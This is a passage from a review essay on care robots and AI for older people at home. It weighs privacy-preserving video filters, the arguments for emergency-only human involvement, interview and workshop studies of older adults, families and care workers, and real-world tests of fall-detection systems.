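| 5. Person not shown | The empty room | Objects that she moves |

Video monitoring does not have to show more of a person in an emergency than in ordinary life. In an example from Padilla-López and colleagues, a man called John lets his daughter see the original video when he is dressed and watching television, but only a silhouette if he falls in the shower. His doctor, who is also a friend, gets no image of him watching television. If he faints while cooking, his son-in-law sees an avatar. John seems to mind being seen naked more than being watched. The scheme can support emergency-only involvement but doesn't require it, since his daughter can also look in when nothing is wrong.

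Hiding more of the body makes an accident harder to judge. *A Vision-Based System for Intelligent Monitoring* (Chaaraoui, Padilla-López and colleagues, 2014), an earlier description of the system, lists what a remote viewer needs to know after a fall: the person's posture and position, injuries, consciousness, breathing, tremors or spasms, and any facial signs of pain. A silhouette shows that a woman is lying on the bathroom floor, but not that her head is bleeding. Asking her can provide some of the missing information. Altcare, another system that Chaaraoui and colleagues describe, first asks the person to confirm the fall. If she confirms it or does not answer, the system alerts the person in charge and sends a short video with a silhouette in her place.

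Tests have covered only part of this scheme. Padilla-López and colleagues showed 28 people still photographs from the internet, altered in the ways listed above except for the empty room. Each participant saw eight images and answered nine questions about each one, such as the person's sex, hair colour, clothing and facial expression. More correct answers meant weaker protection. The skeleton protected people best and embossing worst. The avatar protected people less well than expected because participants described the avatar itself. It was male, so they got the person's sex right only when the person was a man. Backgrounds also contained clues. One participant who saw a skeleton on a running track correctly guessed that the person was wearing shorts and a T-shirt.

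The survey shows which filters hide a person's appearance, but not whether a viewer can tell a serious fall from a harmless one. Its question about activity offered only four answers: standing, walking, running and "I don't know". Padilla-López and colleagues conclude that the filters protect identity as well as appearance, but they did not test whether viewers could recognise someone they knew. They say they would want far more than 28 participants next time.

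They also describe technical weaknesses. If the software loses the person's outline in a single frame, that frame can reveal who she is. The skeleton and avatar need a camera that measures depth, so an ordinary ceiling camera cannot produce them. Chaaraoui and colleagues add that if the system misreads the situation, it may apply the wrong level.

The German survey was more realistic in one respect, since participants watched videos of a person eating, undressing and falling. For the fall, 36.6% would have allowed the original video, the most common choice, and about half chose one of four filters. For undressing, only 6.3% would have allowed the original, and 32.1% wanted no camera at all. People seem willing to show more in an emergency, as the scheme assumes. But on average, participants were slightly unwilling to use even the avatar, the most popular filter, and they thought it was the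 most likely to mislead a viewer. Offermann and colleagues did not test how well viewers could judge the fall either.

### Refusing company and never being offered it

Sorell and Draper accept that someone who dislikes all the company available to her might reasonably choose isolation. But her right to turn down company when it is offered doesn't justify making minimal human contact the default, because a default applies to people who haven't expressed a preference.

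A defender of minimal involvement could reply that regular visits are also a default, and an awkward one to refuse. A woman who asks her care agency for fewer visits may fear that it will be slow to restore them when she needs them. This is a good reason to make refusal easy and reversible. It is a weaker reason to start with no visits, because it is much easier to notice that someone has too many visits than too few. Someone who gets unwanted visits can complain to the visitor, but someone who is lonely under an emergency-only design may have nobody to tell unless she raises an alarm. Sorell and Draper mention anecdotal reports of older people pressing their alarm buttons because they are lonely, which may be their only way of reaching anyone. An emergency-only system would probably count those calls as false alarms.

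### Whether the wish not to be a burden is free

Wang and colleagues describe a stigma in which others see older or disabled people as a burden. They also warn that relatives may press, persuade or even coerce an older person into accepting technology. A mother who tells her daughter she needn't visit because she has the robot may mean it, or may be saying what she thinks her daughter wants to hear.

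However, it would be disrespectful to dismiss every parent's wish not to burden her children as the result of pressure. Parents often want to protect their children's time. If a woman of 50 turned down a friend's help for the same reason, nobody would ask her to prove that she meant it. A practical test is to offer a mother company that takes none of her daughter's time, such as a longer visit from the care worker. If she accepts, she wanted to spare her daughter, not to be alone. The burden argument therefore applies mostly to unpaid care and gives little reason to cut paid care workers' visits. It also assumes that the daughter finds visiting a burden, which she may not.

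Relatives could also use the burden argument to ask for more supervision. Sorell and Draper consider the objection that their framework ignores carers' hard work and sacrifices. On this view, the more an older person's care restricts other people's choices, the less freedom she should have to take risks and the more the robot should report to those people. If she breaks a hip because she refused to use a walking frame, her daughter may have to give up work to care for her.

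They reply that the robots they have in mind are for people with moderate physical disabilities and nearly intact minds, so the conflict with high dependence does not arise. They also think carers should generally have to justify wanting to know or veto something. The first part of this reply mostly avoids the objection, since many people who need a care robot will become more dependent while they own it. The second part is stronger, because a daughter who would have to give up work has a serious reason to be told about falls, but not about her mother's visitors.

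### Who chooses when memory fails

Sorell and Draper restrict the autonomy argument to people who can make their own decisions, and rightly insist that forgetfulness alone does not take this ability away. But dementia may eventually do so, and the person may still have the robot when that happens.

One solution is for the resident to choose in advance, as in visual privacy by context, where the resident sets the levels beforehand. But her later wishes may conflict with her earlier ones. Suppose she asks for solitude while she is well, and three years later she cries for company every afternoon. Her earlier instruction expresses values she held for most of her life, but she now has to live with it and no longer remembers giving it.

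Wang and colleagues suggest advance instructions as a possible solution, but add that caregivers must still look for her assent, meaning words or signs of agreement at the time. They also recommend supported decision-making, in which someone she trusts explains the options in a way that matches her abilities. Both ideas count against involving people only in emergencies, because someone has to explain the options and someone has to notice that she flinches when the robot comes in. She may also reject help because she feels safe when she is not.

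A supporter of minimal involvement might answer that a robot could look for signs of distress, or that a relative could review the settings every few months. The second answer is more convincing, because a scheduled review takes little time and does not require anyone to watch her daily life. But it means that the minimum acceptable human involvement will grow as her memory gets worse.

### Whether autonomy needs other people

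So far, autonomy has meant an individual's right to decide without interference. Supporters of relational autonomy think this definition is incomplete, because people work out who they are and what they want partly through their relationships. A woman may discover that she wants to stop driving when she talks it over with her daughter, or realise how much she dislikes her new pills when her care worker asks about them. If they are right, removing people from her life could give her more control over her decisions but make it harder for her to work out what she wants.

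Those who favor minimal human involvement reply that relationships can also override a person's choices. Wang and colleagues report criticism that too much weight on relationships can lead families to neglect what the older person needs, though they also report that too much weight on the individual can prevent people from making decisions together. In their review, caregivers saw more benefit in technology than older people did, so a decision meant to be shared may easily become the caregiver's.

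Although relational autonomy does not settle how much contact anyone needs, or with whom, it undermines the idea that needing other people makes someone less autonomous. Sorell and Draper also reject this idea, though they put much more weight on the individual. They compare an older person to a sailor who chose his life freely but can only go to sea if a shipping company employs him, so he is autonomous but not independent. Similarly, a woman who decides exactly what her care worker should cook is autonomous even if she can't lift the pan. A robot that lifts it for her makes her more independent, which she may welcome, but not necessarily more autonomous.

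### What should be kept to a minimum

The arguments do not all recommend reducing the same thing.

| Argument | What it implies for supervision | What it implies for contact |
|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Less human viewing of images and data | Little, except that visitors also see the home |
| Autonomy | Only supervision that she accepts, apart from serious danger | Only company that she chooses |
| Embarrassment | No one watching intimate care | Less help from people with intimate tasks, if she prefers a machine |
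| Sparing relatives | Less checking by the family, but perhaps more reports to them | Fewer family duties, but not fewer paid visits |
| Scarce staff | Less routine checking | Fewer visits where the agency cannot find staff |

The case for reducing human supervision is clearly stronger than the case for reducing human contact. Privacy and staffing are both reasons for less supervision, and so is autonomy when the older person has not agreed to be supervised. Only the staffing argument supports fewer visits regardless of what the older person wants, and it rests on a shortage that nobody regards as desirable.

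Less supervision also has a drawback. As Robohub points out, a robot that works without ongoing supervision has to balance privacy, liberty and social contact by itself, and many of these trade-offs call for moral judgement. In practice, its designers will have made many of those judgements beforehand, for people they have never met. An older person who sets her own levels can make some of them herself, but only for situations that someone thought to include in the settings.

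### Emergency-only involvement for the woman of 84

For the 84-year-old woman, a full emergency-only design would end the care worker's two daily visits. The robot would remind her to take her pills and tell nobody if she ignored it. Her daughter could still phone but would get no updates from the sensors. After a suspected fall, the robot would not alert anyone if the woman said she needed no help. Otherwise, a nurse at the agency would see a skeletal outline of her body on the floor and decide whether to send someone.

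An older woman whose care robot called a person only in an emergency, such as a fall, would gain a good deal of privacy. No stranger would come in while she was still in her nightdress, and nobody would discuss her bad nights with her daughter. But problems that develop slowly could be missed. She might leave her pills in the box for weeks, or eat a little less every month, and the robot would not call anyone.

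A more modest version would keep most of the benefits. She and her daughter could choose the privacy levels together while she still understands them, and review them every three months. The robot would report nothing about her days except one kind of event she had agreed to in advance, such as three days of missed pills. The care worker would keep coming for as long as she wanted the company, and would not need to read the robot's log.

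## What older adults, families and care workers say

One side says people want company, and the other says they want privacy and relief for their relatives. Researchers can check these claims by asking people, but most of those they have asked had never used a care robot.

In a 2023 review of 156 papers from 2000 to 2020 on smart home health technologies, Felber and colleagues found no discussion of ethics in 55 papers, all of them empirical studies. Autonomy, which is central to the case for minimal human involvement, came up in 10 of the 12 theoretical papers but in only 30 of the 144 empirical ones.

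Felber and colleagues sorted the contents of the 54 papers on human and artificial relationships into four themes. One is the fear that robots will replace human caregivers, which people linked to lost jobs and greater isolation. Another is the importance of human care, including touch, love and the attention that lets a visitor notice subtle signs of declining health. A third is positive reactions to the technology. Some people liked having it do care tasks or became attached to it, and some welcomed robots in place of human care, which suggested that the idea of "good care" might change. The fourth is cooperation between people and machines, and the harm that could follow without it, for example if relatives withdrew from caring. The themes do not show which reaction was most common.

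In the review, caregivers and researchers often worried more about older people's privacy than older people did themselves. Some older people cared more about cost and ease of use than privacy, and would give up privacy for safety and the chance to stay at home. But many disliked cameras, and some felt watched even by devices without cameras.

### What people miss in a robot

In the largest recent set of interviews, researchers spoke with 27 older people, 17 family caregivers and 23 care workers in German-speaking Switzerland between September 2021 and October 2022. The older people were 87 on average, and about half lived at home. The interviewers showed everyone pictures of several devices and a video clip of Pepper, a humanoid robot.

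*Does Humanness Matter?* (Mihailov and Wangmo, 2025) reports what these 67 people said about Pepper and human care. *Mapping Ethical Blind Spots in the Use of New Technologies* (Wangmo, Tian and colleagues, 2025) compares their views of Pepper with their views of wearable devices and home sensors. *Navigating the discourse on the use of social robot Pepper* (Wangmo, Sieber and colleagues, 2026) adds 49 people from the French-speaking region. The German-speaking group in this third paper matches the earlier one in size, ages and roles, so it appears to be the same people. Agreement between the three papers is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between three studies of different people would be.

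Many of the objections to Pepper were about warmth. Older people called it cold and unnatural, and several participants said that it has no feelings. One care worker said that a caregiver who responds to a person's feelings and takes them seriously is already in a relationship with her, and that a machine could never be. Another said that caregivers learn to listen when someone with dementia repeats herself, but doubted that Pepper could and thought it might mistake her for an aggressive person.

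Newer technology may weaken some of these objections more than others. Pepper dates from 2014, and the German-speaking interviews ended before large language models came into wide use. A newer robot might handle repeated questions much better than the care worker expected, but the complaint that it has no feelings would remain.

In the 2026 paper, Wangmo and colleagues describe older people who rejected the Pepper robot for themselves but did not mind if others used it. Many participants thought people in their eighties and nineties were too old to get used to a robot, and that the next generation would find it easier. Others said they did not need one yet. One older person had at first refused every aid, including a stairlift and an adjustable bed, but later wished they had accepted them much sooner. A refusal in one interview may therefore be a poor guide to what the same person will want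 in two years.

The strongest agreement was on whether Pepper should speak in a relative's voice. People in all three groups disliked the idea when interviewers asked about it. An older person said that if it was the son, it should be the son. Family caregivers thought Pepper should keep its own funny way of talking. But one care worker described a situation in which she would have accepted the deception because nobody else could come. Carers had phoned her about her mother, who had dementia and was raging in the background. No other relative was free, and she could not leave work. She said she would have been glad at that moment to send a Pepper with her voice.

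### Which tasks people would hand over

People accept robots more readily for some tasks than for others. *Unremarkable to Remarkable AI Agent* (Chang, Reig and colleagues, 2025) summarises earlier research in which older adults generally preferred a robot's help with physical chores and finding information, and a person's help with personal care and leisure. Wangmo and colleagues report that a national Swiss study also found more acceptance of robots that assist people than of robots that keep them company.

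Workshops in the UK produced similar answers. *Facilitating the Emergence of Assistive Robots to Support Frailty* (Higgins, Potter and colleagues, 2025) describes seven, held in 2022 with older people, carers, housing support officers and health professionals. Frailty is a loss of resilience in old age that can be physical, emotional and cognitive. The paper counts 61 participants, but some people came twice. After the first workshops, the researchers imagined six robots that would address problems participants had raised, without considering whether anyone could build them. They then asked three groups what they thought of the robots.

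Everyone saw value in four of the six robots. One suggests activities when someone's mood is low, one helps with recipes, one offers an arm on the stairs, and one cleans hard-to-reach places. Opinions differed on a robotic pet. Nobody wanted to use the toileting robot, although most agreed it could help people with greater needs.

That last answer is awkward for the social dignity proposal, which recommends machines for washing, dressing and toileting. The people who would supposedly gain most privacy from a toileting robot did not want one. But many of them may not have needed help using the toilet, so they may have been comparing the robot with managing alone, whereas the proposal compares it with help from another person. They thought it might suit someone frailer, which is closer to the proposal's comparison, but that is a judgement about other people.

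Some people who do think about being washed by others take the opposite view. One older woman in the Swiss interviews said she would rather have a robot bathe her than the many different caregivers who see her undressed. A family caregiver pointed out that most care workers are women, that men can feel ashamed when women wash them, and that this shame persists far into dementia. The caregiver could imagine Pepper lathering someone's back. Focus groups on an automatic shower, reported in *A robotic shower system*, were similarly divided. Some potential users wanted the independence and privacy, while others wanted a person with them. Talking during the shower mattered to them, and those who would support the users thought it mattered especially in home care.

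The reason for a preference is often more useful than the preference itself. The woman who would choose a robot bath was troubled by how many caregivers saw her. An agency could partly address that concern by sending the same caregiver each time. A man who is ashamed in front of women might want a male caregiver. A survey that recorded only that both "prefer a robot for bathing" would not reveal these cheaper solutions.

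People also differ in how much they value having a person bring their meals. One older participant did not want Pepper to handle personal matters but saw no reason why it should not bring food and tablets. Another, who received little human contact in nursing care, valued the people who brought his food because they got to know each other after a while. Sparrow and Sparrow's claim that any care task can provide company therefore holds for some people, but a list that assigns some tasks to robots and others to humans will be wrong for many individuals.

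Care workers' views on which tasks robots should do depend partly on whether they think robots could do them. Wangmo and colleagues cite a Finnish survey in which care professionals doubted that robots could adequately carry, wash or toilet older people, or relieve them emotionally. These doubts are about performance, so better robots might change them.

The care workers and older people who welcomed help with routine jobs usually attached the same condition as the philosophers, hoping that staff would spend the saved time on older people's other needs. Participants in the shower study wanted the time to go to essential care that staff shortages now prevent.

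### When care is a family duty

Adult children can object to a robot because they believe they should provide the care themselves. AboJabel and Abo-Rass (2025), in *Attitudes of Arab Family Caregivers in Israel Toward Robot-Delivered Care*, interviewed 20 Muslim sons and daughters who looked after an older relative for an average of 27 hours a week. All the relatives needed help with basic activities such as bathing or dressing, and none had dementia.

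The interviewer described Dahlia, a fictional 70-year-old widow who has diabetes and high blood pressure and lives alone. Her three children use a robot to help care for her. It does housework, fetches things, entertains her, reminds her to take her medicines and lets her talk to other people. No robot on sale can do all of this by itself.

Eighteen of the 20 interviewees strongly opposed using such a robot for their own parents for any task, even for a few hours. Some became irritated when the interviewer raised the subject. They said children should share the work, in shifts if necessary. If the children could not manage, they should hire a caregiver or consider a nursing home, where their mother would at least have people around her. Several saw the robot as a way for children to get rid of their responsibilities. One daughter said it would benefit Dahlia's children, not Dahlia.

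The other two would accept a robot for physical work if the children kept visiting. One, a daughter, would let it cook but insisted that the children be there and eat with their mother. A son thought relations might improve if Dahlia did not always have to wait for her children's help.

These answers cast doubt on the assumption that relatives want relief above all. Most of these caregivers said they did not want relief, at least not in this way. One daughter said that when she cleans her mother's house and then leaves, her mother is sad because she wanted to talk about the children and the neighbours. The housework was an occasion for a visit, as it is in Sparrow and Sparrow's argument about cleaners.

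However, the same participants favoured sensors that monitor older people without intruding. Some had not known that such sensors existed, and one daughter had found fall sensors hard to get. The participants objected to losing human contact, as supporters of human involvement do, but they may not mind leaving some of the monitoring to a machine.

Culture probably explains part of the result. According to AboJabel and Abo-Rass, earlier studies in East Asia, Europe and the United States mostly found family caregivers open to robots. They also cite a representative survey of Jewish Israelis in which people with a more collectivist outlook thought worse of robot care and of relatives who used it. Participants in their own study said they owed a debt to the parents who had raised them, and AboJabel and Abo-Rass add that Islam obliges people to care for their parents.

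AboJabel and Abo-Rass recommend programmes that teach families about technology and reduce negative attitudes, while respecting their values. Such programmes might address one of the reasons participants gave, the fear that a malfunctioning robot would hand out the wrong medicine. They would do little about the sense of duty, because a daughter can understand how robots work and still believe that she owes her mother her presence.

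AboJabel and Abo-Rass interviewed only the children, so Dahlia's own view is missing. An older woman might well prefer a robot at home to the nursing home that some of the children suggested. AboJabel and Abo-Rass also cite research that links feeling bound by duty to conflicts at work and symptoms of depression among caregivers.

### Monitoring and the visits it replaces

In the Swiss interviews, people disagreed about how monitoring would affect visits. Family caregivers and older people thought that reliable sensors could reduce caregivers' stress, since caregivers would know that their relative was well without going to check. One older participant said that if they were bedridden, a camera might let the nurse see what was urgent and spare both of them constant checks.

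Other older people and care workers saw the same feature as a threat. A nurse who gets an ordinary emergency call has to go, because she does not know what has happened. If she can look through a camera first, she can decide that a visit is unnecessary or can wait. One care worker found this ethically troubling even when the older person had agreed to the camera, because the caregiver would be deciding from a distance whether the person needed help. Most emergency-only designs, including the one with silhouettes and avatars, use visual checks before a response, so this concern applies to them. Preventing unnecessary trips also means fewer visits for lonely people.

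Human supervision without contact did not reassure people. A care worker said it would be a nightmare to have a nursing assistant sit in an office and give orders to five robots. This arrangement satisfies many definitions of a human in the loop, because a trained person supervises every robot, but the care worker objected to having nobody in the room.

Care workers also doubted that reminders could replace someone's presence. One said that a reminder is enough for some people, but others get distracted, throw the pill away because they do not know what it is, or need a person beside them telling them to take it now. Another worried that sensor data would make it harder to take older people seriously when their own description of their health did not match the data. Sensors in a client's home also record care workers, and some felt mistrusted and assessed.

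Participants' worries depended heavily on the device. They associated surveillance with wearables and home sensors, and deception with the humanoid robot Pepper. Nobody raised constant surveillance as a problem with Pepper, even though it has to perceive its surroundings to work. Wangmo and colleagues call these gaps ethical blind spots. They argue that people may lack the information to foresee a risk, or that a humanoid robot may draw their attention to other dangers, such as tearing someone's arm off, which one older person imagined.

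*The ethics of pet robots in dementia care settings* reports a similar gap among nursing home staff and managers, whose concerns stood out in every ethical area except privacy. If people don't mention privacy in an interview about robots, that doesn't mean they have considered it and don't mind.

Participants in the UK workshops accepted monitoring by a robot as long as it suited the person's needs and health. They wanted a medication robot to confirm that the person had taken the pill, not just give a reminder, and a robot that assists people on the stairs to call for help if it failed. They also wanted the older person to keep control. Higgins and colleagues concluded that both monitoring and the robot's autonomy should be adjustable, because too much help can make a frail person frailer, while too little may be dangerous after an illness. Similarly, an older person in Switzerland said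 it would be good to get up now and then to fetch a glass of water, but that this would stop with the robot Pepper there.

### Who should decide

Few studies ask directly who should control the AI. Chang and colleagues did so in the United States, mostly at senior centres in poorer areas. They recruited 16 older adults who considered themselves healthy, and nine older adults with memory problems, each paired with a family caregiver. The AI was an "agent", software that acts on someone's behalf, with or without a robot's body.

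Chang and colleagues showed participants short illustrated stories and asked whether the agent in each had done the right thing. In one, a woman dismisses her son's concern about her driving, and the agent mentions two more dangerous incidents. In another, a man who has wandered off before tries to leave the house while his wife is out, so the agent locks the door and messages her. Other agents report an older person's overspending or tell a daughter that her mother hasn't bathed for days.

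The healthy participants wanted an agent that stayed in the background and did what they told it. Several refused help with money because they could still manage it themselves. Many feared that accepting the agent would make dementia more likely, much as they thought a fall detector might bring on a fall. They were also confident that they would notice their own decline or that their families would step in, though their own stories gave reason to doubt this. One woman said her 92-year-old mother-in-law had knocked about four side mirrors off her car and stopped driving only when a mechanic refused to pass it at its inspection.

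Older adults with memory problems were more willing to let the agent act, but they also worried that it would tell on them. A 69-year-old man said that if he often made mistakes with money, his children would need to know. Another wish was for an agent that would speak up for them when they no longer could. A 70-year-old woman wanted to name it in her legal papers so that it could tell her lawyer, doctors and financial adviser how she wished to live.

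Here the AI would also check the people, which neither position on human involvement quite anticipates. Discussions of supervision usually assume that a person checks the AI. These participants seemed to fear that the relatives and professionals who decided for them might not know or follow their wishes. A healthy participant thought that an agent could also protect family ties, because a son it contradicted would be angry with the agent and not with his mother. That assumes he would accept the agent as neutral, which he may not do if his mother chose it.

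Caregivers wanted the final say because they felt responsible for whatever happened. Some were happy for the agent to recommend things or take part in decisions. They were afraid of missing something important, but also of being overwhelmed by alerts. One wife said the messages would stress her, yet she did not want her husband to hurt himself or anyone else on the road.

So three people or groups could each expect the same agent to obey them. What the 84-year-old woman with mild memory loss wants might depend greatly on when someone asks her. Before her memory got worse, she might insist that the robot tell her daughter nothing. Later she might want it to tell her daughter a good deal, while her daughter might want to decide what it does.

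The two groups of older adults are less distinct than they seem, because participants chose which one to join. Seven of the 16 "healthy" participants reported memory problems on a questionnaire but considered them normal for their age. Only one person in the other group had been diagnosed with mild cognitive impairment, a decline beyond normal ageing that falls short of dementia. The 84-year-old woman could have joined either group, depending on how she saw herself.

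The groups also saw different stories. Healthy people had trouble relating to characters with memory loss, so Chang and colleagues gave them stories about healthy characters and showed the characters with memory loss only to the other group. Healthy participants may have wanted a passive agent partly because their characters needed little help. The older adults with memory problems answered alongside their caregivers, which could have made it harder for them to say that they did not want a husband or daughter to know something.

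### When a robot should call someone

Caregivers of people with dementia have given more specific answers about escalation. For *Stakeholder Insights for Designing In-Home Social Robots for Dementia Disorientation Detection*, Akinrintoyo and Salomons (2026) interviewed 14 of them: four family caregivers, three care workers and seven other practitioners, such as nurses and an occupational therapist. The interviews were about disorientation, in which a person loses track of the time, where they are or who someone is.

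Twelve of the 14, including all the family caregivers, were open to help from a robot that supported the person without correcting her. Nights were particularly difficult because there are fewer staff, and relatives are often absent or exhausted. One care worker suggested the robot could say it was dark outside and not yet time to get up. A mental health practitioner thought that if this got the person back to bed without waking her carer, everyone would be better off.

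Several participants said that telling a confused person the truth may make her angry or overwhelmed, so they sometimes say nothing or go along with her. One care worker thought people would find it easier to hear the time from a computer, because caregivers irritate them by constantly correcting them. Less human involvement might then protect the caregiver's relationship with the person. But deciding when to leave a mistake alone requires judging the person's mood, which the caregivers had learned to do from experience with her.

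Ten of the 14 wanted the robot to involve a caregiver in some situations, mainly when there was a safety risk or the robot was uncertain. These situations go beyond suspected emergencies. If a woman asks the same question six times and then puts her coat on at three in the morning, a robot that is unsure what she will do next should call someone, even though she has not had an accident. But these caregivers did not want to approve each prompt or be messaged about every confused moment. Seven said that whether families kept using a system would depend on how much caregivers could put up with.

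They prefer a middle position, in which the robot handles routine confusion by itself and people handle uncertain cases as well as dangerous ones. Respondents in the survey on emotion-recognising devices preferred that the user be asked first, but that may not work here because a disoriented person may not answer reliably.

Akinrintoyo and Salomons did not interview anyone with dementia, and they acknowledge that caregivers' views may differ from those of people who have it. A caregiver naturally judges a night-time robot partly by whether she can sleep, while the person it sends back to bed might judge it by whether it frightens her.

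### Answers by group and by task

The table compares answers from the interviews, the workshops and the Finnish survey. Each cell describes what some people in a group said, which may not be what most of that group believes.

| Task | Older people | Family caregivers | Care workers and other professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Housework and fetching | Mostly welcome, but some value the person who brings the food | Most of those interviewed by AboJabel and Abo-Rass opposed it, and two would accept it if visits continued | Welcome if the time saved goes back into care |
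| Washing and toileting | Divided on washing; nobody who met Higgins and colleagues wanted to use the toileting robot | A robot might spare people shame | Finnish professionals doubted that robots could do it well |
| Conversation | Useful for lonely people, though many did not want it for themselves | Fear that the older person would withdraw from others | Useful for lonely residents, with the same fear of withdrawal |
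| Monitoring | Acceptable in some rooms, with control over the cameras | Reassuring, and a reason not to go and check | Good for safety, but a nurse might decide not to visit |
| Acting on what the AI notices | People who feel healthy want it to obey them, and some with memory problems want it to speak for them | They want the last word | They want it to call a person if there is danger or doubt |

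Views often differ as much within each group as between groups, especially on washing. The groups differ most clearly on monitoring, where people tend to notice how it would affect their own lives. Relatives think of the trips they won't have to make, while older people and care workers think of visits that may no longer happen.

### How much weight the answers can bear

All these interview studies are small, and their participants volunteered or were recruited through personal contacts and care organisations. The result of 18 out of 20 is striking, but it comes from one group of Muslim sons and daughters in northern Israel and can't be generalised to Israelis, Muslims or family caregivers as a whole.

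Participants also had to imagine the robots they were asked about. The toileting robot was a drawing with a short description, and Dahlia's robot did not exist. People may picture machines from films, or assume that everything works. Some will change their minds, for or against, when they live with a real robot.

Wording also affects how people respond. When Chang and colleagues tried out their storyboards, people with memory problems reacted badly to the words "AI" and "agent" but were more open to the same stories about a "bot". Survey support for "AI care" may therefore partly reflect reactions to the term.

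People's views may depend even more on what they compare the robot with. The adult children in Israel compared it with shared family care, a paid caregiver or a nursing home, and most rejected it. A Swiss family caregiver compared it with no care at all, and thought people in that situation would be very happy to have a robot. These answers do not conflict, but they reflect the dispute over "a robot or nobody", which surveys cannot settle.

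Even a perfect survey would not show what is right. The majority's preference would not justify denying a robot to a woman who wants one, or ending an agency's visits to people who are not content with a robot. For anyone who puts the older person's autonomy first, as Sorell and Draper do, her children's answers count for much less than her own. People's wishes also adapt to what they are used to. Someone who has waited years for a longer visit may say that the robot is fine because she no longer expects anything better.

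Mihailov and Wangmo accept that interviews cannot settle moral questions. They use wide reflective equilibrium, a method of comparing what people say with general ethical principles and revising either until they fit. They conclude that a robot may sometimes give better care because it does not judge or lose patience. To support this, they distinguish two meanings of "human". Every caregiver is human in the descriptive sense, but one who mocks or ignores an older person is not human in the sense of showing warmth and respect. This distinction explains how someone can value human care and still prefer a machine to a particular caregiver.

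The argument is sound but limited, and it has little basis in the interviews. Only a few participants said that a pleasant robot would be better than an unsympathetic caregiver. A robot's patience also takes no effort and expresses nothing, so it can spare someone the harm of an irritated caregiver but can't provide what a kind one gives.

Mihailov and Wangmo go further and argue that robots are unlikely to replace much human care, partly because older people are reluctant to obey them. This does not rebut Sparrow and Sparrow's prediction, which was about budgets. A care agency can shorten its visits whether or not its clients like the robot, particularly if those clients have no other agency to use.

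## Tests of emergency detection and human supervision

If caregivers are involved only in emergencies, the machine must be able to detect when someone needs help. Human supervision works only if the supervisor notices when the machine is wrong. In home care, researchers have tested whether machines detect emergencies much more thoroughly than whether supervisors notice machine errors.

### From a sensor to a call for help

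An emergency system has to sense what is happening, classify it, ask the resident whether she needs help, wait for an answer, and escalate unless she gives a reassuring one. A mistake at any step can leave someone on the floor or send out a care worker unnecessarily.

Meng, Sandoval and colleagues (2026), in *From Companion to Guardian*, describe a prototype of the whole sequence built around a Unitree Go1, a four-legged robot the size of a dog. A webcam and a microphone look for four signs: a sudden drop of the body, lying down for five seconds, closed eyes for five seconds, and phrases such as "I fell". Each sign counts as 1 if present and 0 if absent, and the software adds them up with different weights, up to a maximum of 1:

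risk score = 0.55 × fall + 0.35 × lying + 0.25 × closed eyes + 0.50 × distress phrase

A score of 0.5 or more starts a safety check. Under a separate rule, lying down or closed eyes alone can also start one. The robot stops what it is doing, raises its body slightly, shows a yellow light and asks, "Are you okay?" The more evidence it has, the less time it gives the person to answer.

| Signs detected | Score | Wait before the alarm |
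|---|---|---|
| Closed eyes only | 0.25 | 60 seconds |
| Lying only | 0.35 | 60 seconds |
| Fall only | 0.55 | 60 seconds |
| Lying with closed eyes, which may be sleep | 0.60 | 60 seconds |
| Fall, then closed eyes | 0.80 | 40 seconds |
| Fall, then lying | 0.90 | 20 seconds |

When the robot checks on a person, it waits a limited time for a response. New evidence can shorten that time, but it can't be extended. If the person says "okay" or presses a button, the check ends. If she says "help" or doesn't respond in time, the robot sounds an alarm and can email and text her contacts.

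The researchers chose the weights and waiting times by hand, and their rules have consequences that a user might not expect. If a woman says "I cannot get up", the robot asks whether she is okay and may wait a full minute, because she has not said "help". If she answers "okay" while lying on the floor, the robot will not ask again unless she gets up and lies down again, has a new fall, or says a new distress phrase.

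The tests so far show that the software follows these rules. It passed all 105 automated trials, which used made-up signals. One researcher then acted out five situations in front of the camera, five times each. When the researcher fell and stayed down, the alarm started about 27 seconds after the software first detected the fall.

Meng and colleagues have not yet tested the robot with older adults, in homes, or during everyday activities that should not raise an alarm. They also did not measure how well it recognises falls in different people and rooms, or whether its messages arrive. They expect naps to cause false alarms, because someone who sleeps through the question will set off the alarm after a minute. The dog currently contributes little, because the camera and computer are separate from it and it cannot yet walk over to someone who has fallen.

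### Staged falls and real falls

Chen and Yao (2026), in *Fall detection and pre-impact prediction technologies in older adults*, reviewed 243 studies and found that more than half relied mainly on simulated falls, in which people fall on purpose. Only 21 tested a system at least partly under real conditions with people aged 65 or over. Real falls can be slower and softer than simulated ones, and Yasmin, Mahmud and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Real-World Fall Detection Using Commodity Devices*, report that smartwatches and phones are still poor at detecting soft falls.

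In *TaFall* (2026), a heat sensor detected 98.3% of falls staged by volunteers aged 20 to 39 and mistook 0.65% of other activities for falls. The researchers then ran it for 27 days in four rooms of two care facilities and reported a false alarm rate of 0.00126%. Because the software judges up to 20 images a second, a nurse cannot tell from that percentage alone how many false alarms to expect. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend counting false alarms per day instead. The 27 days also did not test whether the sensor would detect a resident's real fall.

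Kamo, Oyama and colleagues (2026), in *Real-world feasibility of privacy-preserving, non-wearable AI for real-time fall detection*, tested how well an AI detected falls in a Japanese care facility for people with Parkinson's disease and similar conditions. A ceiling camera that measures depth monitored residents' rooms for 6,272 hours. Two researchers watched the recordings without knowing what the AI had flagged, and found 74 falls, all by six residents. The AI had detected 39 of them, or 53%. After a software update, it detected 23 of 34 falls, or 68%, among residents whose recordings were not used in the update.

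More than half of the detector's alarms were false. The published figures work out to roughly one false alarm per room every four to six days. The residents fell often, which kept the proportion of false alarms down. In a home where someone falls once a year, the same detector would produce far more false alarms for every real one.

The facility's staff did worse at noticing falls, recording only 21 of the 74, although none of their reports was wrong. Some of the others may have been minor falls that residents did not mention. But the facility specialised in people who fall, so the result suggests that having people nearby is not a reliable way to detect falls either.

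Sensors that people wear have given mixed results in real life:

- Bagalà, Becker and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Accelerometer-Based Fall Detection Algorithms on Real-World Falls*, ran 13 published methods on recordings of 29 real falls. On average, the methods caught 57% and gave between 3 and 85 false alarms a day.
- In *Sensitivity and false alarm rate of a fall sensor*, 16 older people wore a sensor for 15,500 hours in total. It detected 12 of 15 falls, with a false alarm about every 20 hours of use.
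- Aziz, Klenk and colleagues (2017), in *Validation of Accuracy of SVM-Based Fall Detection System*, detected 8 of 10 real falls. False alarms ranged from none to 0.3 an hour, depending on the wearer.
- For *Examining the Feasibility and Acceptability of a Fall Detection Device*, 18 older adults used a device for up to four months. It gave 84 false alarms and one correct one, and ten participants left the study early.

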